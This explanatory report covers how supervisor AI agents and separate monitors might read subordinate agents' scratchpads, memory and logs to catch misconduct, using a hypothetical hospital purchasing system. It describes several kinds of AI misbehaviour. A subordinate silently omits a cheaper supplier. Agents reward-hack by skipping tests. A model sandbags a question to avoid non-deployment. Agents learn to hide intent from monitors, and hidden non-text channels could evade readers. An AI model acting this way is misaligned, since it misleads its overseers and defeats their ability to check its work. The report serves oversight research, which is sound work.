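# Supervisor AI agents that read their subordinates' memory and reasoning as a form of oversight

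## How supervisors and subordinates work, and what there is to read

In many AI systems, one language model (the supervisor) splits a job into tasks, gives each task to another model (a subordinate) and combines the results. Engineers also call the supervisor an "orchestrator" or "lead agent", and a subordinate a "subagent" or "worker". Subordinates write a lot of reasoning, notes, search queries, commands and messages while they work, but in most systems the supervisor reads almost none of this text.

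The supervisor, or a second model working beside it, would read everything the subordinates wrote and look for signs that one of them was deceiving people, breaking rules or helping another subordinate to do so. The main appeal is that a model can read far more text than a human inspector has time for. But the text can mislead the model that reads it and often contains private information, and agents may learn to write differently if they are penalized for their reasoning.

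In an imaginary hospital, the purchasing department runs a supervisor agent with four subordinates. One handles e-mail with suppliers, another uses patient-use records to work out how many gloves, catheters and doses the wards consume, a third compares prices, and a fourth places the orders. Each subordinate produces 200,000 tokens of text per job, including what its tools return. A token is a word or part of one, and 200,000 tokens come to about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. The four subordinates together produce about 600,000 words per job.

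### How a supervisor divides a job

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search or a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. At any moment, the model can take into account only what is in its context window, which has a fixed size. A long job can overflow that window, which is a large part of why agents have subordinates.

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one such system. When a user asks a question, the supervisor reasons about how to approach it and saves its plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The supervisor then starts subordinates, typically three to five at once, and gives each a written assignment with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits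 of the task. Each subordinate works in its own context window, where it searches, judges what it has found, and searches again before sending back its findings. The supervisor reads these and decides whether to start more subordinates. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

The written assignment matters a lot in this scheme. Early versions of the supervisor wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subordinate then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The supervisor could not correct them along the way because it waited for the whole batch to finish before doing anything else.

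Companies accept such trouble because dividing the work improves results. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subordinates beat Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%, but used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Fortune (2025) reported that, in tests by Google researchers, agents under a central coordinator did 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while agents working in parallel without a coordinator did 57% better. Both results come from 2025 models and from jobs that split easily, so they are weak evidence about work in which every part depends on the others.

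### What a subordinate leaves behind

An agent's record is everything the system saves from the agent's run. The table lists the parts of the record, with examples from the hospital.

| Part of the record | What it holds | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The assignment and the standing rules | "Find the cheapest gloves that can arrive by Friday" |
| Scratchpad | The text in which the model reasons before it acts or answers, also called its chain of thought | The price subordinate considers whether a slow supplier is worth a query |
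| Actions | Searches, commands, file edits, purchases | The ordering subordinate submits a form |
| Tool results | Whatever the tools return | A catalogue page, or a list of patients on a ward |
| Memory changes | Notes and files the agent keeps for later steps or sessions | "Supplier B discounts at the end of the quarter" |
| Messages | Text to the supervisor or to other agents, including the final answer | "Buy from Supplier B" |

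By default the supervisor sees only the end of the last row. Anthropic's developer guide to subagents states that tool calls and their results stay with the subordinate and "only its final message returns to the parent". The subordinate gets the supervisor's written prompt, its own system prompt, its tools and the project's standing instruction file, but none of the supervisor's conversation. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes the same default for LangChain's Deep Agents framework and adds that most coding tools have adopted the supervisor pattern. If each of the four hospital subordinates sends a final message of 500 tokens, the supervisor reads 2,000 tokens out of 800,000, or 0.25%.

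Anthropic's software keeps each subordinate's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and a subordinate that resumes work gets its whole history back. The supervisor may already be able to read some of this record. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, a page on its hosted agents, says that each agent has its own conversation history but all of them share one filesystem and one set of credentials. The supervisor and the other subordinates could therefore read a note that a subordinate saves to a shared folder, but not the reasoning behind it. People can see the most, since customers can trace in a console which agent did what, in what order and why, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

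So ordinary products already keep much of the record that oversight would need, though it can have gaps or alterations. Products differ in who opens it. Most developers have so far chosen not to give supervisors full read access, which would let them open a subordinate's whole record, and their reasons had little to do with oversight.

### Isolation or sharing

One reason to keep context windows separate is that a subordinate's job is to shorten material. Anthropic called the essence of search "compression", in which several subordinates each read a large amount of material and pass on the little that matters. Separation also keeps one subordinate's early guess from steering the others. Hazy Research's *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (2025) also describes small models as compressors that give a larger model a reduced view. The Hazy researchers add that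 nobody has a principled way to decide when to improve the compressor and when to improve the model that reads its output.

One day before Anthropic's post, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had argued nearly the opposite in an essay titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Its first principle, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is to share full agent traces and not just individual messages. The second is that every action carries unstated decisions, and agents that cannot see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones. Yan's example was a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one agent drawing the background and another building the bird. In the retelling by Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, the result could be a photorealistic bird in a Mario-style world, which is useless even though each agent did its own part competently.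 In the hospital, a similar conflict arises if the patient-use subordinate counts gloves in pairs while the price subordinate compares boxes of a hundred single gloves, and the order comes out at twice or half the right size.

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggested. Anthropic conceded that these systems are poorly suited to jobs in which all agents need the same context, and gave coding, which is what Cognition sells, as an example. Yan also wanted the agents doing the work to know what had been decided before them, whereas oversight depends on the workers' text reaching the supervisor. A system can pass context down without passing the workers' text back up. For example, Bengre and Curme describe "forked" subordinates that inherit the supervisor's entire conversation but still return a single final message.

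By 2026 each side had taken up part of the other's position. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) still recommends starting with the supervisor pattern, but warns that the supervisor becomes a bottleneck and that important details often get lost in summary after several handoffs. For work in which agents need each other's findings, it suggests a common store that all of them can read and write. Cognition, meanwhile, started selling a multi-agent system. In *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a coordinating Devin assigns tasks to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, and can message them mid-task, pause them or shut them down. It can also read their full trajectories, the complete record of their work, to see where they got stuck and divide the next job better. This is close to full read access in a commercial product, though Cognition offers it as a way to plan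 and does not mention catching misconduct.

Cognition also found a case where sharing context hurt. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the company's follow-up essay, describes a reviewing agent that checks Devin's code without seeing the coding agent's context. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and 58% of them are severe. Cognition thinks a reviewer with a short, clean context notices more because models reason worse as their context grows. That may well be right, but ZenML gives no comparable figure for a reviewer that shared the context, so the bug count alone isn't enough to confirm it. Bengre and Curme also isolate their reviewing agents, but they do so because a reviewer that has read the supervisor's diagnosis may simply adopt it.

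One argument against letting supervisors read their subordinates' reasoning is that the text fills up the supervisor's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an afternoon when he had four subordinates running on a software project and the supervisor suggested checking on them. The tool it used fetched one subordinate's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, and a second check did the same. All of that text stayed in the supervisor's context for every later step. The judgement that these checks used more resources than anything else in the session came from the supervisor itself, and Garg had no measurements to confirm it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, warns more generally that useful information gets buried under exploration notes and logs, and that the session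 becomes less reliable even when the context window has room to spare.

The hospital's supervisor has to handle the order as well as oversee its subordinates. Reading 800,000 tokens of their work may let it catch a dishonest price comparison, but may also lead it to make mistakes in the order.

### SupervisorAgent

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SupervisorAgent, a model that watches a group of agents and can step in. It is designed to get the benefit of reading the agents' work without reading all of it. Despite its name, it does not assign tasks. It is added to an existing system as an extra agent, without changing the other agents' design.

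A simple filter, which uses no language model, triggers SupervisorAgent when it detects an explicit error, a wasteful pattern such as repeatedly paging down a document, or an excessively long tool result. SupervisorAgent then receives five items, which the paper writes as W = (N, Q_g, Q_l, T_l, S): the supervised agent's name, the overall task, the agent's own task, a local trace of its recent actions with summaries of what it observed, and a summary of its latest step. To diagnose waste across the whole system, SupervisorAgent also receives the global trace, T_g, which covers all the agents' interactions.

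The supervisor can respond in four ways. It can approve what the working agent is doing, since repetition is sometimes the right approach. It can add a hint to the agent's input, or replace a tool result with a cleaned-up version. For difficult errors, it can call another agent to check facts or debug. Replacing a tool result gives the supervisor considerable power, because the working agent never sees the original.

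Lin and colleagues tested the design on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, using GPT-4.1 for all the agents. Adding SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, an open-source agent system, cut average token use per question from about 528,000 to 371,000, a 29.68% reduction. Accuracy stayed at 50.91%. The supervised system got two more of the hardest questions right and two fewer of the medium-difficulty ones, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. AWorld, another system in the comparison, reached 60% with 128,000 tokens and no SupervisorAgent, although the researchers had picked Smolagent partly because it does not rely on powerful outside tools.

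The experiment shows that a model can follow other agents' traces while they work and intervene without lowering their success rate. It does not test whether such a model would notice deception, and the filter makes that doubtful. A subordinate agent in a hospital could steer orders to a favoured supplier without ever triggering the filter, as long as it made no errors, avoided loops and kept its outputs short and tidy.

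### Why look past the final answer

Final answers are poor evidence of how an agent reached them, even when the agent is honest. Users complained that Anthropic's research system missed obvious information, and the company's engineers could not tell from the results alone whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. They could diagnose the failures only after they began tracing the full process. Human testers also found that the agents consistently preferred web pages built to rank high in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. An answer may not reveal this fault, because it can look just as confident when its source is bad.

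An agent that conceals something makes the problem worse, since it also writes the final answer. Suppose the hospital's price subordinate reports, "Supplier B is cheapest, at $41 a box." It had six suppliers to compare but opened only two price lists. It also saw a note that Supplier D charged less, found that D's site required a tedious registration, and decided to leave D out without saying so. How much of this the supervisor learns depends on which of four arrangements the hospital has chosen.

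If the supervisor sees only subordinates' final answers, as is the default in the products described above, nothing alerts it to a problem. The sentence about Supplier B is well formed and plausible, so the supervisor passes it to the ordering subordinate.

If the supervisor or another model reads only the subordinate's actions, it sees the searches, commands and purchases and what the tools returned, but no scratchpad. It can notice that there are only two price lists when there should be six, and it can find the note about Supplier D. It cannot easily tell whether the subordinate was careless or hiding something. For many purposes this hardly matters, because the remedy is to rerun the comparison either way, but it matters more when the hospital must decide whether to trust the same subordinate with next month's orders.

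A supervisor with full read access can also read the scratchpad, which may contain the subordinate's explicit decision to keep quiet about Supplier D, provided that its written reasoning reflects what actually drove the choice. The supervisor knows the purpose of the job and can send the subordinate back at once. It also reads all the clutter that Garg described and anything else in the text, from patients' names to a subordinate's persuasive excuses.

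The last arrangement gives full read access to a separate reader, a model whose only task is to examine the records for misconduct. Cognition's reviewing agent is similar, but it checks the finished code and ignores how the coder produced it. SupervisorAgent is closer, but it works largely from summaries and looks for waste rather than misconduct. In the hospital example, a separate reader would go through the 800,000 tokens and send the supervisor one line saying that the price comparison left out Supplier D on purpose. This keeps the full records out of the supervisor's context, but the supervisor has to trust the reader's report, much as it had to trust the subordinate's answer before.

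## Deciding what is recorded and who can open it

A supervisor can open only what the system saves in readable form, which in 2026 is often much less than the whole record. Anthropic's software keeps a transcript of every subordinate's work, but McCanna looked for the reasoning in such session logs and found only a 600-character signature and no text (*The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*). A hospital supervisor with files like these could not find the price subordinate's decision to keep quiet about Supplier D.

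### Summaries in place of reasoning

The largest developers of closed models do not give customers the raw scratchpad. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no display setting returns it. Customers can get a summary written by a different model or no text at all, and the newer models return no text by default. Customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and their software sends it back unchanged so that Claude can continue its reasoning. OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning and returns a summary only if the customer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature for each step of reasoning and an optional summary, which may be empty.

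Part of the motive is commercial, because a rival could train a cheaper model on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). OpenAI lists some of its restrictions as safeguards against this. The restrictions also block the obvious workarounds. If a customer asks one of the newer Claude models to write its reasoning into its answer, the model may refuse. The hospital also can't just give the subordinate's encrypted reasoning to the supervisor for its model to decode. Anthropic's latest models check whether the text before a block of reasoning has changed, and can reject a block from another conversation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops reasoning when someone has edited or inserted text before it, so passing reasoning across should fail there too.

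Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which is probably enough for a developer improving a prompt but may not be enough for oversight. The key idea in the price subordinate's reasoning is that Supplier B is cheap. The decision to leave out Supplier D might take up one sentence in 40,000 tokens, and Anthropic's guide gives no figure for how often summaries keep such a sentence. If a summary contains nothing suspicious, a reader can't tell whether the summarising model left something suspicious out.

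The newer Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. When a customer turns summaries on, these notes look the same as summarised reasoning, so a reader could mistake them for the reasoning behind the subordinate's actions.

The hospital could avoid all this by running an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) on its own servers. It could then save every token, but the model would usually be somewhat weaker.

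### Instructions that only the models can read

Since early June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has encrypted the instructions that a supervisor gives its subordinates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Developers who open the session history find an unreadable string where the task description used to be. When The Decoder reported this, encryption was mandatory with the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but instructions were still readable with the smallest, Luna.

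OpenAI does much the same in its multi-agent programming interface, which runs models up to GPT-6.2. Customers can see that one agent started another or sent it a message, and which agents were involved, but not the message's contents. Reasoning summaries are unavailable in this mode. Subordinates' ordinary output seems to stay readable, since OpenAI's sample code prints it. OpenAI's separate Agents API is more open and lets customers inspect each subordinate's saved history and look up which agent ran a given command, although the live stream can omit messages between agents. Agents' actions are generally better covered than their words, and OpenAI says companies can send Codex's activity logs to their central security systems.

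When delegation is encrypted, the supervisor and its subordinates can read the instructions, but the hospital's staff and any separate reader the hospital runs can't. If the ordering subordinate buys 10,000 boxes of gloves when the wards need 1,000, the record contains the order, but nobody at the hospital can check whether the supervisor asked for 10,000 or the subordinate misread the number. The instruction they can't read is also the best evidence about the supervisor, which has no supervisor above it.

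Vaughan (2026) lists four questions that company audits increasingly have to answer: who authorised an action, what context the agent had, what it decided, and whether that was consistent with policy. Vaughan thinks encryption prevents a company that does its own auditing from answering the second and third. In June 2026, Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of a payment service, proposed a fix in which OpenAI would keep the encrypted message for delivery and add a readable copy for audit on the customer's side.

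OpenAI has not explained the encryption. The Decoder suggests it may be meant to prevent distillation, or to protect privacy by keeping plain text off OpenAI's servers. Remizov's proposal fits the privacy aim well, because the readable copy would stay with the customer, but it would not prevent distillation, since a rival could train a model on that copy.

### What compaction and restarts remove

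When a job outgrows the context window, the software compacts the context by replacing older text with something shorter. If the hospital's own software does this, the result is ordinary text that a reader can compare with the original. Providers now also offer compaction on their servers. The UK government's AI Security Institute distinguishes the two methods in the documentation for its Inspect testing software, and describes the output of provider-run compaction as specific to that provider. OpenAI describes its version as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* shows a similar encrypted item. OpenAI's multi-agent mode automatically compacts each agent's context separately. After a few hours, each subordinate may therefore be working from a shortened account of its task that the hospital cannot read.

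Compaction can lose important instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. In the hospital, the rule "never buy from a supplier without a safety certificate" could drop out halfway through a job. A subordinate that then broke the rule would not be deceiving anyone, but a reader who had the original instruction and not the compacted version could easily mistake the violation for disobedience.

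Restarts also leave gaps in the record. Rolling an agent back to an earlier point removes everything after that point from the session history, so the hospital needs a separate log of the abandoned work. Changing models partway through a job can also make earlier reasoning unavailable. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the encrypted reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI discards reasoning when a customer switches model families. A job that resumes on a cheaper model may therefore continue without the reasons for its earlier steps. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an agent that retries after a crash can also use a single approval several times, unless the system counts the uses outside the prompt.

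### Agents that belong to someone else

So far the hospital has owned all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment where nobody is in charge.

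The hospital's four subordinates are in the first situation until the e-mail subordinate starts negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. The hospital can record every message from that agent, but not its memory or reasoning. It could ask for access to these in the contract, but the supplier has good reason to refuse, because the agent's scratchpad may contain the lowest price the supplier would accept. If both sides traded through a marketplace, its operator could perhaps hold the full records and open them only in a dispute.

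Ownership can also be unclear inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in mid-2026 and found that specialist suppliers were changing whether companies built or bought agents. If the hospital buys a price-comparison agent as a service, the agent might work only for the hospital while its scratchpad stays on the supplier's servers. The hospital would need to agree with the supplier on who can read the scratchpad before signing the contract.

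Even without the record, an organisation can try to find out who is responsible for an outside agent. Shah and Kathrotia mention a national identity system that links each agent to a legally responsible party. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the link, and an investigator can identify the owner only by compelling both to disclose their parts. That would give the hospital someone to hold to account, but it would not reveal the agent's reasoning.

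### Communication without text

Encrypted messages are still text to the models that receive them, but agents could also communicate without text. A language model converts what it reads into long lists of numbers and stores many of them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. In principle, one model could pass these numbers to another compatible model. Neither agent's transcript would then contain any text of that exchange for a supervisor to read.

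There is some evidence that numbers left in a cache can affect decisions without appearing in the text. In an experiment described by Shah and Kathrotia, researchers aborted part of an agent's work and removed its text from the next request, but left the KV cache on the server. Across seven families of open-weight models, the leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected the decision in all 25. The experiment involved a model's own earlier state, not a message from another agent, and Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep the cache after an abort. Even so, someone reading the transcripts of those 25 cases would not have found what changed the decision.

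To rely on reading, the hospital therefore has to rule out such channels when it designs the system. It can require agents to exchange only text and, if it runs its own servers, log which cache each step used. If a commercial provider does not reveal the state of its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording that the information is missing and, after a rollback, resending the whole prompt without the stored state.

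### Reconstructing a job from several logs

Even if the hospital solved all these problems and had a complete, readable log for every agent, it could still struggle to find out why it had bought too many gloves. Reid and colleagues attribute this difficulty to "distributed multi-agent state", meaning that the information needed to explain an outcome is spread across several agents' contexts.

They describe three ways an investigation can fail. The chain of events may have gaps, such as a missing handoff. The chain may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to find among thousands of others. Or there may be no decisive step. For example, the patient-use subordinate rounds up the wards' consumption, the price subordinate prefers a bulk discount, and the ordering subordinate adds a margin for late delivery. Each choice is reasonable, but together they lead to excess stock. Better records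 help in the first two cases, but in the third the investigator can only attribute the result to the agents as a group.

Steps buried in a log are hard to find, even when researchers have collected the logs for that purpose. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a set of logs from failed multi-agent jobs, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure only 14.2% of the time. Later methods that trace how one event depends on another have done better.

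Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own lasting identifier, because two copies of the same model otherwise look identical in a log. Each handoff should also carry a short, readable form listing the sender, the recipient, the task and the relevant context. Shared accounts make it harder to tell which agent acted. The agents in Anthropic's hosted sessions use one set of credentials, so a supplier's website might log the same customer no matter which subordinate placed the order.

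The hospital could test its records before it needs them. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished jobs from the logs, then measuring how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. If people with plenty of time can't work out what happened, a supervisor reading the same logs probably can't reliably work it out either.

### Memory and its sources

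An agent's memory needs different treatment from its scratchpad because agents revise their memories. A note in March might be "Supplier B discounts at the end of the quarter". By June, after several rounds of tidying, it might be "Always use Supplier B". A supervisor that opens the memory in June finds only the second note. A version history would let it recover the first and see when the change happened. Provenance records would show which agent wrote each version and what it was based on, such as the hospital's own invoices or an e-mail from Supplier B's sales department.

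Reid and colleagues give an example of what can happen without provenance. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, an online experiment, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name in the shared folder, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label naming the file's creator and showing that it had no source would have distinguished it from a real export. Reid and colleagues don't claim that this alone would have stopped the search.

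Tidying up memory also tends to remove the record of where a claim came from. Shah and Kathrotia describe "authority collapse", in which a system merges notes and keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use that came with the source. A salesperson's suggestion can then look like hospital policy. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

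Never overwriting notes also causes problems. When facts changed over time, agents whose memory only accumulated did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that withdrew contradicted notes stayed accurate. So agents should be able to change their working memory, while a separate log keeps the old versions. For each new note, Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the writer, identifiers for the source text, a trust label and the result of any check.

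They also want the system to keep the original conversation for as long as any memory based on it survives. Anthropic's 30-day default for subordinates' transcripts can conflict with this, because a note from March may still guide purchases in June, after the system has deleted the conversation that would explain it. Keeping everything for longer could break privacy rules, which limit how much of the patient data in these records the hospital may store.

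### What makes a record trustworthy

An agent that can edit its own record can remove evidence against itself, so something else should write the record. Shah and Kathrotia assign this job to the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and assembles its prompts. The harness stores each entry where the agent cannot modify it. A shared folder does not provide this protection, and both Anthropic's hosted agents and OpenAI's Agents API give the supervisor and subordinates a common filesystem. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident showed that tampering is a practical danger.

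The log should also be append-only, so that the system can add entries but never change or delete them. Shah and Kathrotia use a hash chain to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, the new fingerprint is

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, and the chain no longer matches. The method has limits. An operator who controls the entire store could recompute the chain, and Shah and Kathrotia leave dishonest operators out of their design. A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the harness never logged.

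Missing entries and timestamps make logs harder to monitor. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could not check whether someone had approved an action beforehand. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. The source of each entry also matters. In the same study, one planted line of text got past a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

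Shah and Kathrotia tested their own design on 240 runs, half harmless and half with a fault they had inserted, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faulty runs. A standard tracing format caught 23.3% and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones. The full record caught 98.3% with no false alarms, and located the faulty step at the same rate. When they removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the share of correctly located steps fell to 48.3%. Each basic entry took well under a millisecond to write, and a thousand entries took up about half a megabyte, excluding the full transcripts.

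These results are good evidence that the extra fields are useful and add little overhead. The near-perfect score is less informative, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields meant to catch them. None of the faults involved a subordinate deciding to deceive its supervisor, and the design still has channels that the harness does not log.

If the hospital builds its system on OpenAI's multi-agent interface, and uses its own software to run the agents' tools and write a time-stamped log that the agents can't access, it would have the records shown in the table.

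| Part of the record | Captured | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The hospital's standing rules, and which agent started which | The supervisor's assignments in readable form |
| Scratchpad | An encrypted copy | Any readable reasoning, even a summary |
| Actions | Searches and orders, with the agent's name and the time | The reasons for them |
| Tool results | Price lists and ward data | Which of these the subordinate still had in view after compaction |
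| Memory changes | Each note as the subordinate saved it | The source of the note, unless the hospital adds provenance |
| Messages | Sender, recipient and final answers | The text of messages between agents |
| The supplier's sales agent | The e-mails it sent | Its instructions, scratchpad and memory |

A reader of this record could tell that the price comparison was incomplete, but not whether the subordinate had left out Supplier D on purpose. To have a chance of finding out, the hospital would have to switch to a service that at least returns summaries, or run an open-weight model itself.

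## What the scratchpad reveals about deception

A reader with the complete scratchpad can find the decision to leave out Supplier D only if the price subordinate wrote it down. In experiments from 2025, agents wrote down such decisions surprisingly often. Researchers have since found influences on models' decisions that rarely appear in the scratchpad, and the newest models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

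### Why a model would write down a plan

A reasoning model first learns to continue human text. It then practises on tasks, writing out its reasoning before it acts, and receives a reward when the result is good. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the most useful reasoning will usually be in plain language and about the task, because the model learned from human text. The reward then makes the model more likely to write such reasoning.

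Written reasoning also steers what comes next. Baker and colleagues imagine a coding agent that must make a program pass its tests and can either repair the program or cheat. If the agent first writes that the job seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, cheating becomes the more natural continuation:

*p*(cheat | scratchpad) > *p*(repair | scratchpad)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to an action given the text it has already written. Training that rewards the cheating also rewards the text that leads up to it.

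This makes a written plan likely but not necessary. There is a stronger reason to expect written reasoning on hard tasks. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and its scratchpad lets it store intermediate results and build on them. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that this larger workspace lets models compute more. When a task takes more sequential steps than a model can do internally, the model has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them. Researchers call such reasoning "load-bearing".

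*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) describes a 2025 test of this idea by Emmons and colleagues. Models that had left a planted influence out of their scratchpads mentioned it when they needed several steps of arithmetic to act on it. The researchers also told models to evade a reader, and the models succeeded only with detailed strategies or repeated attempts. To keep a plan out of its scratchpad, a model has to control what it writes while still thinking the plan through. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this.

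How much this argument helps the hospital depends on how hard the deception is. A model could leave out Supplier D in one easy step, without writing anything. To steer orders to Supplier B for months, the price subordinate would have to invent prices, keep them consistent with the invoices and remember what it had told the other subordinates. It would probably have to work some of that out in text.

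In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing laboratories recommended investing in scratchpad reading alongside other safety methods. They called it promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it.

### OpenAI's detection experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a training run that Baker and colleagues described in March 2025. The agent, a model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini, was then OpenAI's most advanced. It earned a reward when its program passed a set of automatic tests, and it found two tricks that worked on almost every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip tests. Researchers call this "reward hacking". It is a simple form of deception, because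 the agent submits unfinished work that looks finished.

OpenAI used GPT-4o, a weaker model, as the reader. One copy was given only the agent's actions and final outputs, and another was also given the scratchpad. The researchers searched the code for a few characteristic strings to find out which runs had used a trick.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Caught overall | Flags that matched a known trick |
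|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and scratchpad | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the scratchpad reduced the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. The slightly lower figure in the last column is hard to interpret because the readers were looking for any misconduct while the string search recognised only two tricks, so a correct flag for any other trick counted as a mistake. The scratchpad reader found other tricks, such as placeholder code where the tests were weak, altered software libraries and attempts to decompile files that held the solution. It also detected the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff did.

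The agent wrote openly about cheating, noting in one scratchpad that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the task by making a checking function always return true. Recognising a sentence like that takes much less skill than working out from the code that the function is useless, which probably explains how a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker still, caught some of the cheating. A hospital might therefore be able to use an inexpensive model to read its agents' scratchpads.

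But nothing in this run had taught the agent to hide its intentions. When Baker and colleagues penalised a different agent for what it wrote in its scratchpad, it eventually learned to leave its intent out and kept cheating. The 95% also applies only to two tricks that were easy to recognise once someone had noticed them. The researchers found few tricks that the reader had missed, but they had not yet searched systematically.

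### Monitoring Monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The paper defines monitorability as a reader's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is doing harm. Monitorability in this sense depends on the reader as well as the agent. A subordinate that reasoned honestly in French would be unmonitorable to a reader who knew no French. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

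Testing this ability requires knowing what the agent did, and Guan and colleagues establish this in three ways. One is an intervention test, in which they change one thing in the agent's prompt, check whether its behaviour changes, and ask the monitor to identify the influence. For example, they gave models a cybersecurity question and told them that their developers would not deploy them if they had advanced knowledge of the subject. One model's scratchpad included "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

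A process test uses a problem with only a few possible routes to the answer. If a correct solution must use the Chinese remainder theorem, a reader should find signs of the theorem in the scratchpad. An outcome-property test uses a task whose result can show what the agent must have done. If the tests for an impossible coding task pass, the agent must have tampered with them. The hospital could build a similar test by including a supplier whose website is down, since any price the subordinate reports for that supplier must be invented or out of date.

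The researchers score each reader with

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of misconduct that the reader catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless runs that it correctly leaves alone. TNR is therefore one minus the false alarm rate. If a reader catches 80 of 100 dishonest price comparisons and wrongly flags 5 of 100 honest ones, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A reader that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how common misconduct is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A more common measure, F1, can be high even for a reader that flags every run.

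Most of the models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the overall scores at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. As the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking did much better with the scratchpad alone than with only the actions and final answers, and it did best with all three. Longer scratchpads were generally easier to monitor. When scratchpads were short or missing, scores were so low that Guan and colleagues doubted anyone could rely on monitoring to use future systems safely.

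Two of their findings are useful to someone designing a supervisor. A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with much better monitorability. The smaller model uses more computing power overall, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax". They also found, as a preliminary result, that asking an agent follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies helped in many of the tests. The hospital's supervisor can do this by asking the price subordinate why it opened only two of the six price lists, then reading the reasoning behind its reply.

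### Faithfulness and how researchers measure it

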